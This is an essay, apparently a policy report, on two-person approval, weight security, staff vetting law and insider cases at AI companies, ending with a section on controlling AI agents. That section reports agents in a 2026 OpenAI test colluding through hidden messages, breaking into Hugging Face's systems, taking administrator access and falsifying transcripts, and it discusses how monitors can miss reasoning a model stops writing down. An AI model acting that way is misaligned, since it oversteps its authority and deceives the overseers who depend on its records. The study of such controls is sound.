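Confidential computing could protect weights while they are in use. A sealed-off part of the processor decrypts them, runs only code that the company has already audited and releases only the model's answers. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that it is important. But in 2024 it was not ready for production use on the chips that run AI models, and existing versions did not protect against someone with physical access to the chip.

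### What Anthropic says it does

Anthropic has described its own controls in more detail since its 2023 proposal, when it was still putting two-party control in place. According to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company planned in October 2024 to use multi-party authorization and mandatory code review to remove permanent high-level access to the weights. Under the resulting controls, described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025), an employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

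The company introduced these protections with its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological or similar weapons. It also required extra reviews for some changes to code repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure.

But the standard excludes the people a two-person rule is mainly meant to restrain. It covers "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights, but not "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have lasting access to such systems or can request temporary access. Anthropic therefore does not promise to stop an engineer who can request access, although she still needs a colleague to approve her request.

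This exclusion was new. Until May 14, 2025, the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic. The company launched Claude Opus 4 the same month. One could see the change as an honest admission of what the company could achieve, or as weakening the standard just before having to meet it. The main benefit the company claimed for two-party control was protection against stolen accounts, since an attacker who takes over one employee's account is less likely to reach the weights.

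The company was also still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls when it published the 2025 report. Exceptions are normal in a large computer system, but even one, such as a forgotten server that still has a copy of the weights, can make the approval system irrelevant.

Anthropic's plans have since moved towards closer monitoring. In the October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company aims to have central records of all its critical development activities by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by employees and other AI systems. Such records could reveal changes to training that no approver would have understood at the time. The company has also built prototypes of isolated computing environments to find out how much they would slow its work, but has focused less on their physical security.

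### Stated policy and outside checks

Anthropic reports that external auditors reviewed the initial design of its new controls and suggested important improvements. It also says that it holds several security certifications that required audits, and that it hires specialists to test its systems by attacking them. A certification shows that an auditor examined the company's security program, but an employee might still be able to reach the weights alone, and the published report doesn't include a test of that.

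The LessWrong post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, which would include those of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three offer Anthropic's models through their cloud services. An insider at a cloud company might get at the weights through the hardware, without making a request that someone at Anthropic could refuse. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including approval for access, but its security then depends partly on theirs. The post relies on public information, so it can't establish what happens inside the data centres.

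A company can also lose control of a model even if its weights stay secure. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key for using its models, The Next Web reported. For about two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, while it was running without filters to block biological weapons requests. They did not get the weights and didn't need them to use the model, so two-party control over copying would not have prevented this.

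### RAND's security levels

RAND's five security levels provide an outside standard. Each level lists the measures a developer would probably need against a certain class of attacker. The lower two are mostly good general practice, and the second does not cover insiders. The measures most relevant to the two-person rule are in the upper three.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Measures involving consent or supervision |
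|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Two approvals for changes to sensitive code; approval by several people, including a senior executive, for each complete copy of the weights; no more than 20 people able to make copies |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | A delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that controls access to the weights; no physical access for one person or a pair without further approval |
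| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works with the system alone; several people approve any removal of information from the isolated network |

The 24-hour delay at level 4 is meant to counter an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers. Without it, the attacker could propose a malicious change from one computer and approve it from another overnight. The delay gives other people a day to notice. This is an easy way to guard against common-cause failure, since the attacker would have to deceive everyone who sees the change.

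Anthropic's two-party control resembles part of level 3. However, RAND intends level 3 to stop insiders, including disgruntled employees with legitimate access, and Anthropic's 2025 standard does not cover many of those employees. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the industry, estimates that the leading AI companies are at roughly level 3, but the estimate is not based on an inspection.

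RAND also suggests ways to reduce the number of requests that need approval. Researchers often have to run experiments on the weights but rarely need to copy them elsewhere. A company could let them run any code on a protected server and limit how much data leaves it, for example to one gigabyte per researcher per month. One researcher would then need about 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model, and an attacker who took over 50 accounts would need 20 months. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief could manage with a tenth of the data, which would cut these times to about eight years for the lone researcher and two months for the attacker with 50 accounts. The limit is a strong defence against one dishonest researcher but a much weaker one against a group, unless the company also caps the total for all accounts.

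Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless access is cut to a few dozen people at most, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. They disagreed most about the upper two levels, especially about measures that would slow down research. RAND judged level 5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and thought that companies would probably need government help to reach it.

The levels also cover only the theft of weights. A company could reach level 4 and still let one person edit a deployed model's instructions or add poisoned training data. Banerjee and Aarne point out that no comparable framework exists for protecting models from secret changes, so a developer that wants a two-person rule for most of the actions in the earlier table has to work out the details itself.

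### Who could bind a chief executive?

These controls depend on the company wanting them to work. A chief executive could order the security team to grant an exception, replace an approver who refuses, or change the policy. Two people may be able to confirm that an order is genuine but have no power to question it, as with the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons.

RAND's list of possible routes to the weights includes cases where some or all of a company's leaders cooperate with the attacker. At security level 4, it recommends giving the security team a veto, in practice as well as on paper, over decisions that could weaken security. It also wants employees to know how to report suspicious access outside the company, for instance to the FBI if a senior official is involved. These measures help more against a leader who wants to avoid attention than against one who is willing to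 dismiss the head of security openly.

An outsider could hold part of a key. In the two-of-three arrangement, though, a chief executive with one share and a subordinate with another could rebuild the key without the outsider knowing. To prevent this, the company would have to make the outsider's share necessary. For example, it could write the secret 7 as 5 + 2, give the outsider the 5 and keep the 2, which it could split further among its own staff. This would still protect only stored copies, because the company's own machines must decrypt the weights to run the model.

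Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. According to Anthropic, the trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports since April 2026, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. The company has also expanded the ways employees can report possible violations of its safety policy, and it plans to give independent evaluators a permanent place inside the company. These arrangements make it more likely that someone would find out about a dangerous decision and object, but none of them requires an outsider's consent before the company copies weights, switches off a safeguard or releases a model.

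A law could go further, but its wording would matter. In its June policy proposals, Anthropic (2026) counts the "unauthorized exfiltration" of a model's weights (their removal without permission) as a critical safety incident. If the chief executive can authorise a copy on his own, one he orders for his own purposes is arguably authorised. The definition would restrain him only if the law or company rules also required consent from someone he can't dismiss.

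## Could an AI developer run a human reliability program for its staff?

Two-person approval can't stop two dishonest employees who work together, and it doesn't cover harm an employee can do without anyone's approval, such as reading a secret document and passing on its contents. A human reliability program is meant to reduce both risks. An AI developer could set one up without a government requirement, though employment law would limit what the developer could ask of its staff.

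### Insider cases at AI companies

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software for its AI supercomputers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. Over the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, he did not tell Google about either role.

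A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade secret convictions stood, and on September 1 the judge sentenced him to 12 months less one day in prison (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). He is appealing.

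Google could hardly have required a second person's approval each time an engineer opened a document. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers argued that much of the material was open to a wide range of employees and contractors. Google could have narrowed that access or watched uploads more closely. According to court documents described in ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, he pasted material into a note-taking application, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them. Google learned of some uploads only in December 2023, about 19 months after the first.

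Screening Ding when he was hired would probably have found nothing, since the thefts began three years later. Continuous evaluation had a better chance of catching him. He travelled to China for business meetings, and prosecutors said he had an intern scan his badge to make it seem he was at the office. But he would presumably have lied to an evaluator too, so Google would have had to compare its own badge, travel and computer-use records.

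A more recent case is unresolved. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. Nine days later, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company. AP's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that he had no authority to use the room, which had no camera when someone installed the device. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights.

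Prosecutors later said they had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings on the former OpenAI engineer's computer, and that he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). They also said they were not aware of evidence that he had committed espionage. He denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia and has pleaded not guilty to the only charge against him, intercepting conversations. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that a judge ordered his release on bail in November and that his trial is due to start in January.

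A locked door or a camera would have been the simplest protection against the bug. A reliability program might have looked at Alfozan's foreign ties. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that he had made 20 trips to Saudi Arabia in five years, and that prosecutors said a member of the royal family was trying to recruit him for an AI project. Many immigrants visit home often, and an OpenAI engineer can expect job offers, so these facts look more worrying after an arrest than they would have before it.

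Nobody has accused either man of taking model weights. The unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and the contractors' use of Mythos Preview also involved people with some inside access, but better access controls would have addressed both more directly than a psychological interview. Companies have little reason to publicise such cases, so there are probably others. The known cases are a good argument for restricting and monitoring access, but a weaker one for examining employees' health or private lives.

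### What nuclear power companies do

Private companies already run reliability programs at American nuclear power plants. Under section 73.56 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations, anyone who wants to enter a plant's protected areas without an escort must first pass checks of identity, employment, credit, criminal history and reputation. They must also take a psychological test, and a clinician interviews them if the results raise concerns. Their supervisors also review them every year. The company repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, or every three for people in some sensitive jobs, including administrators of important computer networks.

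An AI developer could copy this idea of checking administrators more often, as well as the right to respond. A worker who loses access must receive the reasons and a chance to answer them, and can ask for a review by managers who took no part in the decision.

Part 26 of the regulations, on fitness for duty, requires companies to conduct at least half as many random drug and alcohol tests each year as there are people covered. At that minimum rate, if each selection is independent of earlier ones, about 61 percent of workers go untested in a given year, but none can predict when they will be tested. Part 26 also limits many workers to 16 hours of work in any 24 hours and 72 hours in any seven days. AI companies could adopt such limits for people who approve critical actions, because exhaustion is a more common problem than disloyalty. They would need no medical information to do this.

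Both programs survived a recent effort to cut federal regulations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Sunset Rule* (2025) generally left the requirements for licence holders unchanged. In Part 26, it put a conditional expiry date on the rules for testing facilities run by power companies, because none of their programs still uses one. The commission's *The Sunset Rule* (2026) confirmed that this took effect on January 8, so those rules will expire in January 2027 unless the commission extends them. The commission is also revising its regulations more broadly under another presidential order, so other details may change.

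Commercial employers can run a demanding program for many years, as nuclear plant operators have done, but those operators do so because federal regulation requires it. They must all follow the same rules, so a technician can't avoid them by moving to a rival plant. An AI engineer who dislikes one company's program can take a job at a competitor that has none.

### What pathogen laboratories do

Research laboratories are a closer match to AI developers, because their staff are scientists who publish, move between countries and can choose other work. After the anthrax letters, the US government considered requiring a national reliability program for everyone with access to dangerous pathogens. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised the government against it.

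The board found too little evidence that such programs reduce the insider threat to justify the burden. It also feared that intrusive checks would drive scientists out of important research. Researchers already had to pass an FBI check against a list of disqualifying facts, such as a serious criminal conviction. The board preferred to strengthen this system, along with good hiring, attentive supervision and a culture in which people report concerns.

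The government then chose something in between. Since 2013, laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, have had to assess people's suitability both before and after giving them access. Staff must be able to report concerns about themselves and their colleagues. The regulation lets each institution design much of the process. Institutions can therefore avoid the HRP's most intrusive parts, but two laboratories could reach different conclusions about the same scientist.

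The board's argument about evidence applies at least as strongly to AI companies, which lack the decades of records that the nuclear programs have. Its argument about burden depends on how many people the program covers, and a rule for every pathogen researcher in the country would cover far more people than a rule for a few dozen employees who can copy model weights.

### Which checks would be lawful?

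A private employer in the United States can't copy Part 712 unchanged. Federal law restricts several of the program's checks, and states often add stricter limits. California's limits matter most because many AI companies are based there.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prohibits most private employers from requiring, or even suggesting, a polygraph test. A company investigating a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage, may ask an employee to take one if the employee had access to the property involved and the company reasonably suspects them. It still can't dismiss someone just for failing or refusing the test. Polygraphs are poor at screening, so an AI developer loses little by not using them.

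**Medical and psychological examinations.** Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer can't require a medical examination before offering someone a job. After making an offer, it can require one if it does the same for everyone entering that kind of job. Once the person starts work, an examination must be job-related and necessary for the business. The employer usually needs objective evidence that that employee has a medical problem that affects their work or makes them dangerous.

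Federal guidance allows periodic medical examinations in some public safety jobs, such as firefighting, if the employer limits them to what the job requires. A developer could argue that jobs with access to dangerous model weights are similar, but relying on that argument would be legally risky. A psychological test designed to reveal mental disorders counts as a medical examination, but a questionnaire about honesty or work habits may not. A separate law on genetic information also bars the examining doctor from asking about illnesses in the employee's family.

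**Drug and alcohol tests.** Federal disability law treats an alcohol test as a medical examination, but not a test for illegal drugs. California's constitutional right to privacy applies to private employers, and courts there have generally been more willing to accept tests of applicants than random tests of employees, unless impairment would endanger people. In *Luck v. Southern Pacific Transportation* (1990), a California appeals court upheld damages for a computer programmer whom a railway had fired for refusing a random urine test. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, also has an ordinance against random testing.

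**Off-duty conduct.** Companies may normally require employees to disclose outside jobs and stakes in competitors. Such a rule would have required Ding to disclose both his Chinese companies. Companies can probably also ask people in a few sensitive posts about contact with foreign governments, if they ask everyone in those posts. But a California employer can't control its staff's political activities. It also can't discriminate by marital status, so asking staff to report a divorce, as the Air Force does, would be risky. State law also protects most off-duty cannabis use.

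**Financial records.** An employer needs a person's written permission to obtain their credit report, and must give them a copy before using it against them. California bars credit checks for most jobs but makes an exception for those with access to valuable trade secrets, which would probably include work on unreleased models. A private employer also can't fire someone solely because they have been bankrupt.

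**Nationality.** Employers can't discriminate by national origin, so refusing to certify engineers because they were born in China would almost certainly be unlawful. Immigration law also protects US citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from discrimination based on citizenship status. People on temporary visas have less protection, but favouring them over protected workers is also risky. In August 2026 OpenAI agreed to pay $3.2 million to settle allegations that it had preferred temporary visa holders to American workers (Axios, *OpenAI to pay $3.2M to settle DOJ worker discrimination case*, 2026).

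Under US export controls, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, and the employer may need a licence. Permanent residents are exempt. Ding and Alfozan were both permanent residents at the time of the alleged conduct, so the rule would not have stopped either of them.

### What a government contract or a new law would change

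If a company works on a classified government contract, the government can investigate the staff who need access and decide whether to clear them. It normally clears only US citizens. The company may reserve those jobs for people who meet the requirements, because discrimination law makes exceptions for the government's security rules. California's protection for cannabis users has a similar exception for jobs that require a federal background investigation or clearance.

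However, the company can't use a contract to get its whole staff cleared just because it wants the government to vet them. An engineer who trains a commercial model may not need classified information, even if a foreign intelligence service wants a copy of the model.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven frameworks that enforce security rules in American industries and describes several ways to close this gap. Under the lightest, voluntary cooperation, the government could give AI developers more access to its personnel vetting programs. An industry body could certify companies that meet common standards, or federal agencies could buy AI only from authorised developers. The strongest is a law that imposes security standards on every developer of high-risk models.

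Only a law could require the same checks at every major developer and change what employment law permits, but Mitch and colleagues expect this option to impose the largest burden on companies. Their version includes whistleblower protections, which would be very important if the law also gave companies new powers to examine staff.

### The case for vetting

Supporters of vetting point to the attacker's resources. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes state espionage organisations with more than 1,000 staff. Such an organisation could attack a company's computers while recruiting employees at every level. A technical control that stops one dishonest engineer may fail if the same foreign service has recruited an engineer, an approver and an administrator.

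Because a company can't recall stolen weights, some intrusion into employees' private lives may be reasonable to prevent even an unlikely theft. Banks and nuclear plants already check the backgrounds of people they trust with assets that are much harder to move.

A good program could also help honest employees. If a foreign government threatened an engineer's parents, she would need someone at the company who could quickly suspend her access and contact the authorities without treating her as a traitor. Without such a person, she might feel she had to choose between her family and her job.

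### Objections and replies

**The company would lose foreign talent.** AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China. It is based on where people earned their undergraduate degrees and appears to count researchers worldwide, so the share at American companies may be lower. But many of the best engineers at these companies are immigrants. Standard government background checks can take months or years, and some candidates would go elsewhere instead of waiting. Investigators may also be unable to verify someone's early life in a country that won't cooperate.

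Sella Nevo, who led RAND's report on securing model weights, told AI Frontiers that most work at AI companies doesn't require direct access to the full weights of the best models. He was discussing RAND's highest security level, and said its strictest rules would affect only small groups. This is a strong reply to the worry that a reliability program would have to cover the whole company, but a weaker one if the few people who need access are also those the company would find hardest to replace. A company should therefore first reduce the number of people who need access, for instance with the protected servers that RAND suggests.

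**Employees would be afraid to speak up.** Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, saying they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes a public letter in which the three said the company's communications about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also said they had talked to board members and senior executives about their outside contacts.

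Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but it gave no details and put nothing in writing.

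OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. According to its statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, an investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. The company keeps most employment matters private, so outsiders can't tell who is right. This is a problem because colleagues who can't tell whether a dismissal was fair may decide it's safer to stay silent.

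These were ordinary dismissals, and OpenAI was not running anything like the HRP. A formal program would arguably be an improvement, because a Department of Energy worker who loses HRP certification gets written reasons and can ask for a hearing. But managers could also use a formal program to sideline a critic, as they could with the HRP's temporary removals.

If a program makes employees afraid to give warnings, the harm could cancel its benefits. Suppose a serious insider theft would happen once every 20 years without the program, and the program prevents half of these thefts, or one every 40 years. Suppose also that employees' warnings would otherwise prevent an equally serious accident once every ten years. If fear of the program stops a quarter of those warnings, it causes one such accident every 40 years, and the company is no safer than before.

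A California law in force since January 2026 bars large AI developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The law does not appear to protect reports to outside evaluators such as METR, and it doesn't cover every employee or every kind of safety concern.

**The leaders who run the program may be the main risk.** A chief executive who wanted to misuse a model could have the security team certify loyal staff and remove anyone likely to object. The two-person rule would then be weaker than with no screening, because both people would have been chosen for their loyalty to the chief executive.

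The usual reply is to include senior executives in the program, but this helps only if someone else evaluates them. At a nuclear weapons plant, a federal manager who doesn't work for the contractor makes the final decision. An AI company has no such official, so it would have to appoint an outsider and give up its power to overrule that person. This objection seems the most serious, because a badly controlled program could increase the harm it was meant to prevent.

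**Vetting would catch few spies.** Spies are so rare that nearly everyone who failed a screening test would be innocent, and staff who fear losing their jobs may avoid medical treatment. Supporters can reply that vetting also deters people and that a company need not dismiss anyone over a single warning sign. But neither point justifies intrusive medical or psychological checks, because information that is less private and cheaper to collect, such as undisclosed outside work, was more relevant in the Ding case.

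**Engineers would move to rivals.** Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers asked to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Yearly disclosures and a slower route to certain permissions are much easier to accept than isolation. If these requirements still deterred engineers, common standards across the industry would help, though any agreement between companies on hiring must comply with competition law.

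### A limited version

A developer could avoid many of these problems with a much smaller program than the HRP. Suppose a developer with 4,000 employees certifies 60, including the people who can copy complete sets of weights, those who approve copies, the administrators of the approval system, and the executives who could order an exception. At the invented plant's cost of $5,000 per certified worker, the program would cost $300,000 a year, compared with $20 million for the whole staff. The cost per person would probably be higher, because a program for 60 people still needs experienced staff.

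Before certifying someone, the company would check their identity, references and employment history, and ask them to disclose outside work, interests in competitors and contacts with foreign governments. Staff would update these disclosures every year. The company would not use polygraphs, routine medical examinations or random drug tests. If a supervisor had objective evidence that illness was affecting someone's work, an outside doctor could examine them and tell the company only whether they could do the job and with what restrictions.

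The security team could suspend a person's access immediately but would have to give written reasons within five working days. The person would keep their pay and do other work. Finding other work would be easier than at a plutonium plant, since an engineer who loses access to the weights can still write code. An independent panel would have to approve any suspension longer than 30 days and reach a final decision within 90.

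The panel might consist of a retired judge, a security specialist and a member chosen by employees. Its members would serve fixed terms, and the chief executive could not dismiss them. They would also examine a random sample of cases in which the company had kept someone on after a warning sign.

Someone who lost certification could appeal to an arbitrator who had not taken part in the decision. The company would have to show that removal was more likely than not justified, and the arbitrator could consider evidence of recovery, which Part 712 excludes. These appeals would sometimes return a risky person to a sensitive post, but the two-person rule would still apply to them, and a fairer process might make people more willing to report problems early.

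If a suspended employee had raised a safety concern in the previous year, the panel would review the suspension within a week. An insider might raise a false concern to get this protection, but he would gain little because his access would stay suspended during the review. The company would also tell employees which outside bodies they could contact, what they could share and whom to ask when unsure. Clear rules on this might have prevented the dispute at OpenAI, or at least made it easier to settle.

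The support for these features varies a great deal.

| Feature | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Few certified posts | Both nuclear programs try to limit posts, and screening for rare traits mostly flags innocent people | How many posts are enough |
| No polygraphs | The National Research Council's review found them too inaccurate for screening | None needed, since the law bars routine use |
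| Deadlines and written reasons | Federal agents spent years on paid leave, and poor records at Oak Ridge left complaints hard to test | The limits of 5, 30 and 90 days |
| Medical confidentiality | Little direct evidence about how many workers avoid treatment | That privacy will encourage people to seek help |
| Independent panel and appeal | Little evidence comparing outcomes with and without one | That outsiders will resist pressure from executives |
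| Protection for people who report concerns | The OpenAI dispute shows that such fears exist, but not how common they are | That a quick review will reassure people |

No public evidence shows that such a program would stop a determined spy, so a company with limited money should first restrict copying and monitor access. The independent panel is the hardest feature to set up, because the executives who would have to create it are among the people it would restrain. If a board won't give the panel a binding vote, limiting the program to disclosures and access checks would be safer than giving those executives a new way to judge employees' loyalty.

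## Do these controls still work when AI agents do the work?

Certifying 60 employees does not check the AI agents that work alongside them with many of the same permissions. Agents already write most of the code at Anthropic. The company reported in June 2026 that its Claude models write 80 percent of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder put the share at over 90 percent.

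In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the nonprofit METR studied agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that these agents could launch a small "rogue deployment" and might have a motive for doing so. The term refers to agents operating on their own without any person knowing.

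### The incidents disclosed in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, without the full safeguards it applies for customers. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that agents instead found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

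Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. These figures are approximate because the investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered often unreliable.

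The agents' assignments were part of the problem. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. A technician given an impossible job may also start taking shortcuts, and examining him would not correct the assignment.

One of OpenAI's teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs. As with Major Hasan's files, the information did not reach the people who needed it.

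Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. An outside partner had left internet access open by mistake, and the models had been told they had none. According to a letter published by the office of US Representative Casar, the earliest incident took place in April and went undetected for about three months.

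### What the two companies changed

Both companies added barriers between agents and the internet and expanded monitoring. OpenAI now requires a monitor for all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. The monitor is software that checks an agent's written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

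This rule resolves doubt against the agent, as Part 712 does against the worker, and a pause does much less harm than a wrongful removal. But agents can do a lot in half an hour. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company is also building a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds, and is clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. A two-person rule would suit restarts, because they can wait for a second opinion.

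Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes software that detects when a model is trying to escape its test environment, blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The company paused some tests and training while it made such changes. It had already reduced the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that contain model weights, as part of a wider security effort that began in April.

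### Treating AI systems as insiders

Before these incidents, some security specialists had proposed extending personnel security to AI. In *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, Martin and Mercer (2025) describe a human insider as someone who breaks an organisation's trust through conduct that could do harm. They argue that the description also fits AI if it refers to an entity instead of a person. They divide protective measures into those an organisation applies before trusting someone and those it applies afterwards, and look for AI versions of each.

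*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for US government agencies, some of which now run AI models on classified networks. Most government rules on insiders apply to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover AI. Pistillo and colleagues recommend hostile testing, continuous monitoring, and defined grounds for withdrawing a model's access. They acknowledge that misbehaviour in experiments doesn't prove that models will misbehave in use. Some of the team work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

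They also call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. That overstates the similarity, because several parts of a reliability program have no good equivalent for an AI agent.

| Part of a reliability program | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Verifying which model produced an output | Doesn't show who gave the model its instructions |
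| Examination before certification | Tests before granting access | Behaviour may differ outside the tests |
| Yearly renewal | New tests after each update or change of role | Updates may come faster than thorough tests |
| Continuous evaluation | Monitoring of reasoning and actions | Gaps in coverage and unreliable records |
| Removal | Withdrawing permissions from the model | May stop the work of every copy |
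| Fear of punishment | None | |
| Life history | A short record of earlier versions' behaviour | A new version may behave differently |
| Presence in one place | None | |

**Identity and testing.** Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether an output came from a specific set of model weights, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. Once a company knows which model it has, it can test that model far more thoroughly than any psychologist could examine a technician. Martin and Mercer point out that a company can run many automated tests quickly, without the model losing patience.

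Even so, a large number of tests can miss a rare failure. If a model fails in 3 of every 10,000 cases, there is about a 5 percent chance that it will pass all 10,000 tests. At that failure rate, a company whose agents make 30,000 requests a day could expect nine harmful ones. The calculation also holds only if the tests resemble real work. Anthropic admits that its audits before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as the incidents did, and it has since added tests for that behaviour.

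The same model can also behave very differently in different settings. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software OpenAI provides to customers. A developer should therefore certify a model for a particular role, with particular instructions and tools, much as the Department of Energy's doctors assess a person for a particular post.

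**Monitoring.** OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It already had monitors in July but had not applied them to these tests. The estimate also benefits from hindsight, because the company improved its methods by studying the incident.

The records may be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, although all the falsification it saw was small-scale. A developer therefore needs records that agents can't alter, including independent records from the systems the agents act on.

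Monitoring can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. If a developer trains a model to avoid reasoning that looks suspicious, the model may learn to stop writing that reasoning down but still do the same things. Anthropic tries not to train on its models' written reasoning for this reason, but found that it had accidentally done so in some training runs. Similarly, a technician may stop seeing a doctor because she would have to report the treatment, though training can have this effect on a model even if the model doesn't fear the consequences.

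**Removal.** A company can withdraw an agent's permissions at once, without medical reports, paid leave or a hearing. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible for the July attack. But a fault in one copy of a model is probably present in every copy, so the company may have to suspend a model it relies on for much of its work. Its managers would then be under the same pressure as managers with only four certified technicians, and might keep the model running despite their doubts.

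**Deterrence has no clear equivalent for AI agents.** A person may decide not to steal for fear of prison or losing a career. It is unclear whether anyone can meaningfully hold an AI system accountable. Martin and Mercer suggest deterring outsiders from manipulating AI systems instead, but this doesn't address an agent that misbehaves on its own.

An AI system also has no childhood, previous employers or criminal record. Martin and Mercer suggest that an organisation such as the UK AI Security Institute could record wrongdoing by AI systems. Such a register would help spot repeated problems in a model, but a clean record for one version would be weak evidence of how the next would behave.

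Finally, one officer in a Minuteman launch centre can't reach both keys, but one AI agent could operate two accounts, and one employee can start thousands of agents. Approval software that only counts accounts could therefore accept a request and an approval from the same source. The physical security keys suggested earlier would prevent this, provided that no agent could operate them.

In the incidents, OpenAI had given many of its agents no tools for communicating, but more than a thousand of them communicated anyway. Martin and Mercer's observation that AI systems generally don't interact with one another unless people assign them to teams is therefore already out of date.

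### Can an AI be the second person?

An AI reviewer would easily meet some of the Department of Energy's conditions for a team member. It can have technical knowledge of the task, know the rules and examine every step without getting bored. It can also respond within seconds at any hour. But it might not reliably recognise a wrong act and stop it.

One exchange in the July incident looked like a two-person rule. An agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems, noted in its reasoning that this was unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued. The second agent had no authority to approve anything, and it was pursuing the same forbidden project.

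Some other agents recognised the activity as unethical and took no further part. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, and raised an ethical concern about doing so, the agent that replied rejected the idea. AI systems can therefore object to wrong acts, but we can't reliably estimate from these examples how often they will.

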